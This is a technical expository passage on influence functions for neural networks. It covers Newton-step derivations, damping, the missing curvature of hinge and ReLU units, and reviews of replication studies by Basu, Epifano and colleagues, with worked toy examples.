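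### A Newton step from a point that is not a minimum

An appendix to the paper derives the Newton-step result mentioned earlier, which explains why the formula could work at such a point. Let g be the gradient of the average loss J at the trained parameters θ₀, and let H_z be the Hessian of the loss on the removed example z alone. Taking a weight ε away from z changes the gradient from g to g − ε∇L(z, θ₀) and the Hessian from H to H − εH_z. A Newton step then moves the parameters by

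−(H − εH_z)⁻¹ (g − ε∇L(z, θ₀))

Koh and Liang drop every term that contains ε² or the product of ε and g, which leaves

−H⁻¹g + εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀)

The first term is the same for all examples, so to first order it shifts all the actual changes in test loss by the same amount, which does not affect the correlation. The second term is the usual influence estimate.

Dropping the product of ε and g is safe only if g is small. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, keep that product. Write d for the common step −H⁻¹g. The part of the movement due to the removed example then becomes

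εH⁻¹ (∇L(z, θ₀) + H_z d)

To first order, the expression in brackets is the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀ + d, where the common step ends. The usual formula instead uses the gradient at θ₀, where training stopped.

The earlier example of fitting one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the difference. Suppose training stops at θ₀ = 3, short of the minimum at 4. Then g = −1, H = 1 and d = 1. The table compares the estimates with what happens if training continues to the new minimum:

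| Point removed | Total change from θ₀ | Change due to removal | Usual formula | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −1 | −2 | −1.75 | −1.5 |

With the extra term, every estimate is three quarters of the true effect, as at the minimum. The usual formula's estimate is only an eighth too small for the 10, but it is zero for the 3. Its estimates still correlate perfectly with the true effects, because all four points have the same curvature and so the missing term is 0.25 for each. In a neural network the curvature differs between examples, so leaving out the term can change the ranking. Wei and colleagues nevertheless leave it out of their main experiments, to stay consistent with existing methods.

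The appendix argument therefore requires a usable inverse and a nearby local minimum. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the inverse is usable only with enough damping, and (H + λI)⁻¹ then replaces H⁻¹ in both terms. The minimum must be near enough that each example's gradient changes little on the way there, so that H_z d is small compared with ∇L(z, θ₀). Even when both conditions hold, the argument describes only a single Newton step, and an experiment is needed to find out whether 30,000 steps of Adam have a similar effect.

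### How strong the evidence is

The correlation of 0.86 covers only the images with the largest predicted effects, and selecting extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. As a rough approximation, suppose that the predictions for all 5,500 training images follow a bell curve and that the scatter around the best straight line is the same for large and small predictions. A correlation of 0.86 among the top 100 would then correspond to about 0.80 among the top 500 and 0.53 over the whole training set.

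Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén (2018) measured the correlation for the top 500 in a replication, *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They trained the same network using Koh and Liang's code and the same damping. For the same test image, a 6 that the network misclassified as a 2, the correlation was 0.742. For a 6 that the network classified correctly, it was 0.805, even though the actual changes in loss were more than a hundred times smaller. The original result therefore did not depend on one training run or one badly written digit.

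The method failed when Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén trained the network on only 100 images. The loss appeared to settle at around 0.5, but the estimates did not correlate with the results of retraining. Some predicted changes were of the order of 10¹³, while the actual changes were below 0.02. Such large errors suggest that λ = 0.01 was too small to cancel a negative eigenvalue, which would leave the quadratic with no minimum for conjugate gradients to find, but the thesis reports no eigenvalues that could confirm this. Influence functions also failed to predict the results of retraining in the students' own implementation, where the network reached a stable training loss and high accuracy. They concluded that the approach works only under specific circumstances and with certain settings.

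The choice of damping is one of those settings. Koh and Liang report results for a single value, λ = 0.01, and don't explain why they chose it. They also don't give the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, although the network has only 2,616 parameters and a desktop computer can find all the eigenvalues of a matrix that size in seconds. Without it, we can't tell whether λ was many times the size of that eigenvalue, as a stable answer required in the four-parameter example, or only just above it. Testing several values would also have shown how much the correlation depends on λ. In their own experiments, Wei and colleagues found that estimates with λ = 0.01 matched further training better than those with λ = 0.001.

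The logistic regression also had a constant of 0.01, the coefficient of its penalty on large weights. This penalty was part of the loss, so retraining minimised the same loss that the formula used. In the network test, the damping changed only the estimate.

Retraining for a limited time introduces some damping, as stopping LiSSA early does. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.003, stopping after 30,000 steps is roughly equivalent to damping of 0.01. Adam uses a different effective step size for each parameter, so no single figure applies to this test, but a longer or shorter retraining run might have agreed best with a different λ.

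The result also depends on continuing from the trained parameters. In the thesis, the parameters moved a distance of 0.032 when training continued without one image, and 4.49 when it restarted from new random parameters, about 140 times as far. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports a check in which the two procedures ended close together. Continuing does not guarantee that a network stays near its old minimum. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues saw the test loss jump sharply as they continued training a network on MNIST, and took this as a sign that it had left the minimum.

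Noise in the retraining runs may have made the estimates look worse than they were. For each removed example, Wei and colleagues continued training with 100 random seeds and averaged the results. They then subtracted the average change across all the removals to take out the drift common to them. In every case, averaging over more seeds brought the actual changes closer to the estimates, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the improvement.

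Koh and Liang compared scores with and without the inverse Hessian for logistic regression but not for the network, so we don't know how much of the 0.86 correlation plain gradient products would have achieved. Wei and colleagues made this comparison on small networks trained with SGD on tabular data. At first, gradient products matched the effects of further training better than conjugate gradients or LiSSA did, but the match got worse as training continued. The two solvers' estimates held steady or improved, though they never reached the gradient products' best level. This fits the Newton-step argument that the inverse Hessian describes where training would end up, not its first few steps, but it is weaker evidence that the solvers' estimates are accurate.

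These later experiments matter because the 2017 network was trained with Adam, and its result may not carry over to plain SGD. Adam takes relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients, so it can make more progress along flat directions in the same number of iterations. Those directions often dominate an influence estimate. A limited run of Adam might therefore agree with the estimate better than an equally long run of SGD, but Koh and Liang did not compare the two optimisers.

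The network's size and units also suited the method unusually well. It had about two training images for every parameter, whereas many modern networks have far more parameters than examples, and so have many directions in parameter space that the data barely constrain. Its tanh units are smooth, so the second derivatives existed everywhere. In the same paper, influence estimates for a model with a hinge loss, which has a kink like a ReLU's, were inaccurate until Koh and Liang smoothed the kink.

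## Hinge losses and ReLU networks

Hinge losses and ReLUs violate the influence formula's assumption that the loss is twice differentiable. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), penalises a classifier whenever s, its score for the correct answer, falls below 1. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, h), where h is the weighted sum of its inputs. Each function consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Its second derivative is zero on each piece and undefined at the kink, where software normally returns zero. Hessian-vector products therefore contain no curvature from the kinks.

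### What a second derivative misses at a kink

A function can curve even if its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, the average of max(0, w − k) over 1,000 values of k evenly spaced between 0 and 1 is nearly equal to ½w² for w in that range. The second derivative of ½w² is 1, but the average consists of short straight segments, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks. Its slope changes only there, rising by a thousandth at each kink.

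The average loss of a ReLU network has a similar structure, because the loss on each training example has kinks at different places in parameter space. Removing an example and retraining can move the parameters across some of these kinks, and the slope of the loss changes at each one. The Hessian at the starting point does not include these changes.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call this "missing curvature" in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. They study it with smooth units of the form xΦ(βx), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting β = 1 gives the GELU, a popular alternative to the ReLU, and the unit approaches a ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is about 0.8β at zero and is large only within a distance of about 1/β, so the area under it stays at 1. In the limit, the second derivative becomes an infinitely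 narrow spike of area 1, which software replaces with zero.

A very close approximation to the ReLU is not necessarily better for computing curvature. With a large β, the few units with inputs inside the spike contribute a great deal and the rest almost nothing, so the computed curvature depends on which units happen to have inputs near zero.

### Koh and Liang's support vector machine

Koh and Liang tested the hinge loss on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights w, here 0.005‖w‖². The task was again to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For a random test image that the SVM misclassified, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss after removing each of the 100 most influential training images. With the raw hinge loss, the influence function considerably overestimated the changes.

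The hinge contributes no second derivative, so the Hessian comes only from the penalty and equals 0.01 times the identity matrix. It no longer reflects how strongly the other training examples constrain the weights, and the formula just multiplies each gradient product by 100. If the penalty were half as large, the same weights would give estimates twice as large.

Koh and Liang replaced the hinge loss in the influence calculation with t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), a smooth curve that approaches the hinge as t shrinks. They kept the weights of the original SVM and compared the estimates with the results of retraining on the original hinge loss. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1, so t did not need to be chosen precisely.

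An SVM with a single weight w shows what smoothing repairs. Let the penalty be 0.2w², and let examples A and B have the hinge losses max(0, 1 − w) and max(0, 1 − 0.5w), each with weight one half. The minimum is at w = 1, exactly at A's kink. The table gives the change in w after removing either example while the other keeps its weight:

| Example removed | Actual change | Raw hinge | Smoothed, t = 0.001 | Smoothed, t = 0.1 |
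|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, on its sloping piece | 0 | −0.625 | −0.002 | −0.15 |
| A, at its kink | −0.375 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.15 |

Removing B leaves w at 1 because of the kink in A's loss. The raw formula doesn't account for the kink, so it predicts a large change in w. Smoothing replaces the kink with a large curvature, 125 at t = 0.001, which makes the predicted change nearly zero.

The effect of removing A is harder to predict. A supplies nearly all of the smoothed curvature, and the influence formula still includes that curvature when estimating the effect of A's removal. The estimated change is therefore almost zero, while the actual change is −0.375. Koh and Liang don't report how many of their 100 images lay at a kink.

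A Newton step that drops the removed example's curvature solves this problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems*, smooth the loss, take such a step from the minimum of the smoothed loss, and let the smoothing shrink to zero. In the limit, the weights can move only in directions that don't change the score of any remaining example at a kink. For the one-weight SVM, their formula gives the exact changes of 0 and −0.375. The formula assumes a convex problem with a unique minimum.

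### Why the SVM result is only suggestive for ReLU networks

Koh and Liang note that the hinge resembles the ReLU, and suggest that researchers could train models with non-differentiable parts, then swap in smooth versions to calculate influence. They did not try this on a ReLU network, as their network used tanh.

An SVM's minimum often lies exactly at the kinks of several examples, as it did for example A, but there is no particular reason for a ReLU network stopped by SGD to be exactly at a kink. *Nonlinear Inductive Matrix Completion based on One-layer Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the Hessian of a ReLU model can exist at a given point with probability 1, because there are finitely many examples and the ReLU is smooth almost everywhere. Even where the Hessian exists, it can fail to reflect nearby kinks that retraining may cross.

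Smoothing the hinge always adds positive curvature because its slope rises at the kink, but smoothing a ReLU can add curvature of either sign. When a ReLU switches on, the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's input changes from zero to the slope with respect to its output. If a larger output would reduce the loss, the new slope is negative, so smoothing the kink adds negative curvature and could make the Hessian harder to invert.

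Smoothing the hinge loss also leaves the SVM's scores unchanged, because the hinge is applied to the scores, but smoothing the ReLUs inside a network changes the output of each layer. The gradients are then those of a slightly different network, and the original parameters may no longer be near a minimum of its loss.

### A network with two weights

ReLU networks can cause trouble even away from their kinks, as a network with one ReLU shows. Let the output be w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with x = 1 and both weights equal to 1. The loss is half the squared error, and e is the output minus the target. The ReLU is active and far from its kink, so the network behaves like the product of two weights in the earlier example.

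The Gauss-Newton matrix G has 1 in all four entries, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The Hessian H has the same diagonal, but its off-diagonal entries are 1 + e. Its eigenvalues are 2 + e, in the direction where both weights grow, and −e, in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks.

A positive error therefore creates negative curvature. If either weight rises by a small amount d and the other falls by d, the output becomes (1 + d)(1 − d) = 1 − d². This slight decrease reduces the loss if the output was too high. With e = 0.05, the eigenvalue is −0.05. Damping of λ = 0.01 raises it only to −0.04, while λ = 0.1 raises it to 0.05.

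With several training examples, e becomes the average of error times input over the examples that switch the unit on. In this small network the average is zero at a minimum, but larger networks have many such averages, and they need not all be zero at once.

*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves a bound on the difference between H and G for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. As long as no unit switches on or off, every eigenvalue of H − G has absolute value at most the average product of the error's length and the input's length. The two-weight network reaches this bound, since its H − G has eigenvalues e and −e. In a network trained for the paper, the largest eigenvalues of H and G stayed close for most of training. This closeness is weak evidence about influence estimates, which depend heavily on the small eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, an error of 0.05 changes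 the largest eigenvalue by only 2.5% but moves the other from 0 to −0.05.

### Curvature within and between layers

H and G had the same diagonal entries because each layer contained a single weight. In a larger network of this kind, each layer's block of H equals the corresponding block of G. If the other layers stay fixed and no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in that layer's weights, so the network itself adds no curvature. When two layers change together, their weights multiply, which produces the extra e between layers.

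Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, derive this result by working backwards from the output. Let M be the matrix of second derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the inputs of a layer's units. Then

M = B Wᵀ M′ W B + D

where M′ is the same matrix for the next layer, W contains the weights between the two layers, and B is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes. D is also diagonal, and each entry is a unit's second derivative times the slope of the loss with respect to its output. The Gauss-Newton version follows the same rule without D. Both start from the same matrix at the output, and D is zero for ReLUs away from their kinks, so the two remain equal at every layer. Multiplying by the layer's incoming activations then gives equal blocks for its weights.

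For the usual convex losses, the blocks of G have no negative eigenvalues, so neither do the within-layer blocks of H. All negative curvature in such a network comes from interactions between layers. H's eigenvalues cannot all be negative, because their sum equals the sum of H's diagonal entries, none of which is negative. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues add up to 2 for every value of e.

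Hong and colleagues call the difference between H and G "block-hollow" for ReLU networks, meaning that its within-layer blocks are zero. They chose tanh units for their experiments to avoid this restriction, so their measurements of how the difference shrinks during training may not carry over to ReLU networks. A method that keeps only the within-layer blocks gives the same result whether it starts from H or G, but it loses the interactions between layers. For the two-weight network with e = 0, dropping these interactions turns G into the identity matrix. In the limit of zero damping, this doubles an example's score on itself, computed from output gradients, from 1 to 2.

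*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) studies second derivatives with respect to activations and finds that piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs are not enough for this result if the network has other nonlinear operations, such as normalisation or multiplying two activations together. The equality of H and G within layers is therefore unreliable for transformers, which use both operations.

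### Damping and the scaling of weights

Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the two-weight network's output for any input, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. The same is true for any other positive factor. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) treats such symmetries as a general limit on what data can determine, since different weights can produce the same function even when the best function is unique.

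Damping distinguishes between these equivalent networks. At x = 1, the gradient of the output with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (w₂, w₁). Write g for this gradient and ‖g‖² for its squared length. With one training example, G is ggᵀ, and the example's damped score on itself, using output gradients, is

gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g = ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + λ)

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | ‖g‖² | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
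| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

All three networks compute the same function, and their scores approach 1 as λ goes to zero. At λ = 1, the first two score 0.67 and 0.81. At λ = 10, the third network's score is more than five times the first's.

Some of this difference reflects how the networks train. Gradient descent changes the output of the (2, 0.5) network about twice as fast as that of the (1, 1) network, so a short retraining run would also change their outputs by different amounts. If retraining continues until both fit the data, their outputs match, but the damped scores still differ.

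The full Hessian is more sensitive to scaling because the damping it needs also changes. With e = 0.05, its negative eigenvalue is −0.05 at (1, 1) and about −0.024 at (2, 0.5). Damping of λ = 0.03 therefore makes it positive definite at (2, 0.5) but not at (1, 1). At λ = 0.024, the damped Hessian at (2, 0.5) is almost singular and gives a self-influence score of 26, compared with 0.96 for the equivalent (1, 1) network.

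Fixing one weight in each pair would remove this freedom. *Nonlinear Inductive Matrix Completion* does so for a ReLU model with one layer of units, and proves that the Hessian at the true parameters is then positive definite with high probability. Weight decay, which penalises the squared weights during training, favours one scaling. For example, among positive pairs with a product of 1, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares. Without such a penalty, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the final scaling depends on the random initial weights.

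### Units that few examples switch on

When a training example leaves a ReLU off, the ReLU's slope is zero, so that example contributes nothing to the gradient or curvature for the unit's weights. If few training examples switch the unit on, the curvature for those weights is close to zero and the damping term λ determines the estimate.

Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 training inputs are 1 and the last is −1, and that the network has a second ReLU with an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Only the last example activates this ReLU. That example's output gradient has a squared length of 2, and the curvature of the average loss in its direction is 2/10,000, or 0.0002. Its damped score on itself, again using output gradients, is 2/(0.0002 + λ). This is 20 at λ = 0.1 and 196 at λ = 0.01, while the other examples each score about 1. When λ is much larger than 0.0002, the score is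 nearly proportional to 1/λ.

We multiply this score by the squared error and divide by n to get the effect on the example's own loss. The effect is zero if training has fitted the example perfectly, but if SGD stopped before that, the predicted effect depends almost entirely on λ.

A solver that estimates G from a sample of the training data may leave out this example. The curvature is then zero and the score is 2/λ, which grows without bound as λ approaches zero. With the full training set and squared error, the score stays bounded because each example contributes curvature along its own output gradient.

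A test input can also activate a unit that no training example activates. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks* defines an "admissible feature domain" of inputs whose output gradients are combinations of the training examples' gradients. Outside this domain, part of the inverse-Hessian-vector product grows as 1/λ. If G includes every training example, this part doesn't affect their scores, because their gradients have no component in that direction. It does affect the predicted influence of a new example that activates the same unit.

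Botev and colleagues point out that units with zero slope reduce the curvature information passing back through the network. They suggest a small slope on the negative side, as in max(0.1x, x). This keeps some curvature for every example but does not remove the kink or the scaling symmetry.

### Comparisons with smooth units

Few studies directly compare influence estimates in ReLU and smooth networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* reports similar effects of depth and weight decay for ReLU and tanh on the small Iris dataset, and leaves the role of the ReLU's linear regions to future work. This suggests that kinks were not the main source of error in those small networks, but the result may not hold for larger ones.

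Stronger evidence that the missing curvature matters comes from Dauphin and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with a penalty on the length of the gradient. With this penalty, each training step includes a Hessian-vector product, as each step of an influence solver does. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty strength increased to 0.1, accuracy rose for GELU and fell for ReLU.

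They then changed only the second derivatives that the software returned. Replacing the ReLU's missing spike with a smooth bump brought its accuracy close to the GELU's. Setting the GELU's second derivative to zero made it perform about as badly as the unmodified ReLU. Since the units' outputs and first derivatives stayed the same, the second derivatives must have caused the difference.

This experiment measured accuracy after training, so it does not show that the bump would improve influence estimates. But unlike smoothing a ReLU network, the method leaves the network's outputs and gradients unchanged. A researcher could compute influence scores for one trained ReLU network with and without the bump, and compare both sets with the same retraining runs. The bump may add negative curvature, so the two sets of scores might need different damping. The bump would not affect estimates that use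 the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the network.

Separately trained ReLU and GELU networks would be harder to compare, because removing an example may have a larger effect in one than in the other. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) trained networks with and without each of 20 randomly chosen examples, and tested how well an attacker could tell whether an example had been in the training data. The attack worked better on GELU networks than on ReLU ones. If removing an example has a larger effect in GELU networks, that effect stands out more from the randomness of retraining, and influence estimates could correlate better with it even if the inverse Hessian were no more accurate.

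## Basu and colleagues' tests from Iris to ImageNet, and the replies

Koh and Liang had found that influence estimates matched the results of retraining on one small network with smooth units. Three years later, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi tested which other networks the estimates work for. Their paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, begins with a network small enough to invert its Hessian exactly and ends with a 50-layer classifier trained on 1.2 million images. The estimates were accurate for some small networks and poor for most large ones. Later researchers have disputed whether network size caused the poor results, and whether retraining is a good enough standard for judging the estimates.

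### Iris, with an exact inverse

The Iris dataset contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. Basu and colleagues' basic network had one hidden layer of five ReLUs. If every unit has a bias, the network has 43 parameters, so its Hessian has fewer than 2,000 entries and is easy to invert. They trained the network for 60,000 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They removed training flowers one at a time from the most influential sixth of the dataset and continued training for 7,500 steps after each removal.

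For a network trained with weight decay, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.97. Without weight decay, it was 0.51. The Hessian was singular without weight decay, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 before inverting it. They also compared the predicted and actual distances the parameters moved after each removal of a training point. The mismatch was much larger without weight decay.

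An inaccurate solver cannot explain the correlation of 0.51, because Basu and colleagues inverted the Hessian exactly. When they switched to LiSSA, the correlations dropped only slightly, though by more in deeper networks. The error must therefore come from the influence formula, the damping or the retraining runs.

One possible cause is that the network's loss had no minimum without weight decay. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that classifies every training flower correctly can always bring its loss closer to zero by scaling up the weights of its last layer. Further training therefore keeps moving the parameters, whether or not a flower has been left out of the training set. Weight decay stops this growth and creates a minimum at finite weights.

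At a fixed depth, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the mismatch in parameter movement became especially large beyond five layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth. In one test, raising the weight-decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 substantially reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

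Basu and colleagues suggest that high curvature makes the first-order approximation inaccurate. Their measurements fit this explanation, but a large eigenvalue does not by itself cause error. A Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss whatever its curvature, and the direction of highest curvature usually contributes little to the estimate. The estimate becomes less accurate if the Hessian changes between the old parameters and the retrained ones, or if many eigenvalues are so small that the result depends mainly on the damping. Both problems could get worse in deeper networks, and the largest eigenvalue is not enough to tell which of them caused the error.

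### Weight decay changes the model, damping only the estimate

Weight decay and damping both add a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, but only weight decay changes the parameters that training finds. It penalises their distance from zero while the network trains. Damping penalises distance from the parameters that training has already found, so it changes only the influence estimate. The two are easy to confuse, and Koh and Liang even describe their damping as equivalent to L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights.

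The earlier example of fitting one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why this matters. Removing the 10 changes θ by −2, and the influence formula gives −1.5. Damping of λ = 1 doubles the Hessian and halves the estimate to −0.75, while the actual change is still −2. A training penalty of ½θ² also doubles the Hessian, but it moves the minimum from 4 to 2. If we keep the penalty and the other points' weights fixed, removing the 10 changes θ by −1.14, and the formula gives −1. The estimate is more accurate under weight decay because the penalty also limits how far retraining moves θ.

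In a neural network, weight decay can also change the curvature of the loss itself. The table returns to the network with two weights, output ab and target 1, and gives the Hessian's eigenvalues at a minimum where a = b:

| | Output ab | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay or damping | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay, 0.05(a² + b²) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

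The penalty adds 0.1 to both eigenvalues, just as damping does. It also shrinks the weights and leaves an error of −0.1 in the output. The smaller weights and the error together lower the eigenvalue in the steep direction by 0.3, and the error raises the one in the flat direction by another 0.1. Weight decay therefore narrows the eigenvalue spread by lowering the larger eigenvalue and raising the smaller one, while damping raises both equally.

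Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, show that this effect on the steepest direction extends beyond toy networks. The largest eigenvalue tends to grow during training, and they found that weight decay consistently slows this growth. In fully connected networks, enough weight decay kept the eigenvalue well below two divided by the learning rate, the level where theory predicts it will settle.

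Bae and colleagues varied weight decay and damping separately in a fully connected network trained on a tenth of MNIST. More weight decay brought the estimates closer to the retraining results in every respect they measured. More damping made the solver more accurate, but it also moved the estimate's target away from ordinary retraining, which doesn't penalize the parameters for moving from their old values. One reason to accept this difference, according to Wei and colleagues, is that damping's penalty keeps the parameters near the trained model, where the quadratic approximation is more reliable.

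The Iris tests do not separate weight decay's effect on the conditioning of the inverse from its effect on the trained model. Epifano and colleagues, who repeated the tests, give the weight-decay factor as 0.005. With the penalty as Basu and colleagues write it, this directly adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue, ten times the damping they used for the network without weight decay. Retesting that network with damping of 0.01 would show how much of the rise from 0.51 to 0.97 came from each effect.

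### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Basu and colleagues next trained a small convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, closely following Koh and Liang. They report in a footnote that they trained it for 500,000 iterations "to reach convergence". Koh and Liang trained theirs for the same number of iterations and said that it had not converged. Weight decay may have helped the newer network converge, but the number of iterations alone doesn't show that it did. If it did not converge, the retraining runs again mixed the effect of removing a training example with the effect of further training.

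With a weight-decay factor of 0.001, the Spearman correlation between the estimates for the 100 most influential training images and the results of retraining ranged from 0.92 to 0.38, depending on the test image. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image. Correlations began to fall once the factor exceeded 0.01. On Iris, a factor of 0.075 had worked better than 0.03, so no single value suits every network.

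The correlations were much lower for 100 training images around the 30th percentile of influence, partly because images selected this way have nearly equal estimates, so a small error is enough to change their order. The lower correlations confirm that the high ones reported for the most influential images do not extend to the whole training set. This may not matter to someone who only wants to find a few very influential images.

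For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used two test images per network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. LeNet is an early convolutional network, with 44,000 parameters in this version, while the VGG and ResNet classifiers are much deeper. The table gives a selection of the Spearman correlations:

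| Dataset and network | Highest loss, weight decay | Median loss, weight decay | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
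| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlations fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all did better without weight decay, which complicates the advice to train with it. Basu and colleagues used a weight-decay factor of 0.001 throughout, and they suggest that different networks may need different factors.

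However, the sample is only 40 removals, so a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16. By the usual approximation, none of the three improvements is significant at the 5% level, including ResNet-18's rise from 0.42 to 0.69. The drops in correlation without weight decay for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and the small MNIST network are far too large to be explained by this kind of noise. The table is therefore good evidence that weight decay helped some small networks, but only weak evidence that it harmed larger ones.

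The deeper networks also did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST in most of these comparisons. Basu and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a harder task, which leaves a network of the same size less over-parameterised. The advantage did not extend to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A ResNet-18 trained on it gave a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11 across eight test images.

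### ImageNet

In their largest test, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. For each, they removed the 50 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. All the correlations between estimated and actual changes were below 0.15.

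They then continued training for two epochs without removing any training images. Top-5 test accuracy barely changed, from 92.30% to 92.34%, but the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. The larger change must belong to the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.08 to begin with. The fox's loss therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.63, and the gila monster's rose by about 80%.

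A drift of this size would not affect the correlations if it were the same in every run, but the retraining runs varied a great deal. Each training image has less than a millionth of the weight in the average loss, so removing it may well have less effect than a small variation in the drift. A 1% variation in the drift of 0.68, for example, would be about 0.007. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the influence formula, because no method could predict differences that are mostly noise.

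Basu and colleagues checked for convergence by measuring the length of the gradient, averaged over batches of 128 images. It was 20.2 for their network and 15.9 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. A batch's gradient need not be zero even at a minimum, because only the average gradient over the whole training set has to be zero. The comparison therefore suggests that the two networks were in a similar state, but it does not show how close either was to a minimum.

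To get a stronger signal, Basu and colleagues propose removing groups of images. In large networks, their preliminary results for groups were no better than for single images. For ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on the size of the group. Removing a larger group has a clearer effect, but it also moves the model further from the point at which the formula was calculated.

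Sindlinger and colleagues also retrained small GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data. They tested whether high-scoring examples had properties relevant to a model's output, such as a particular grammatical construction or fact. The examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property itself, and the results differed between grammar and facts. This result is more encouraging than the one for ImageNet, but relevance is a weaker requirement than predicting the size of a change in loss.

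### Epifano and colleagues repeat the tests

Epifano and colleagues suspected that the effects of depth and width came from too few training runs. They repeated each Iris test 50 times with different initial weights and compared networks trained with and without weight decay. They also tried stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from several points in training, and Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. For each run they removed 40 training flowers and calculated the Spearman correlation as before.

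In an analysis of variance, width and depth had no significant effect on the correlations for any kind of network. Epifano and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier paper. Their paper is inconsistent about curvature. In the text, they report that the largest eigenvalue grew significantly with width and depth, as Basu and colleagues had found, but in a figure caption they report that it did not differ.

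Their experiment also differs from the original in ways that could explain the result. They used damping of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and chose the training flowers with the highest loss instead of the highest influence. They also computed influence from the last layer's parameters alone, and in the Iris tests they retrained only that layer. If the layers below stay fixed, the usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's weights. Each hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had the same number of weights at every depth. This design removes most of the ways in which depth could harm the Hessian, so although the 50 repeats are an improvement, they test an easier problem.

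The two groups partly agree on regularisation. Epifano and colleagues found that estimates on Iris were more accurate for regularised networks, and that the Bayesian ones did best in almost all cases. Weight averaging helped only without weight decay. These gains disappeared on larger datasets. Epifano's group trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always with regularisation, and repeated each test 10 times. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation. They had reproduced the failure on larger networks, and they concluded that regularisation does not reliably prevent it.

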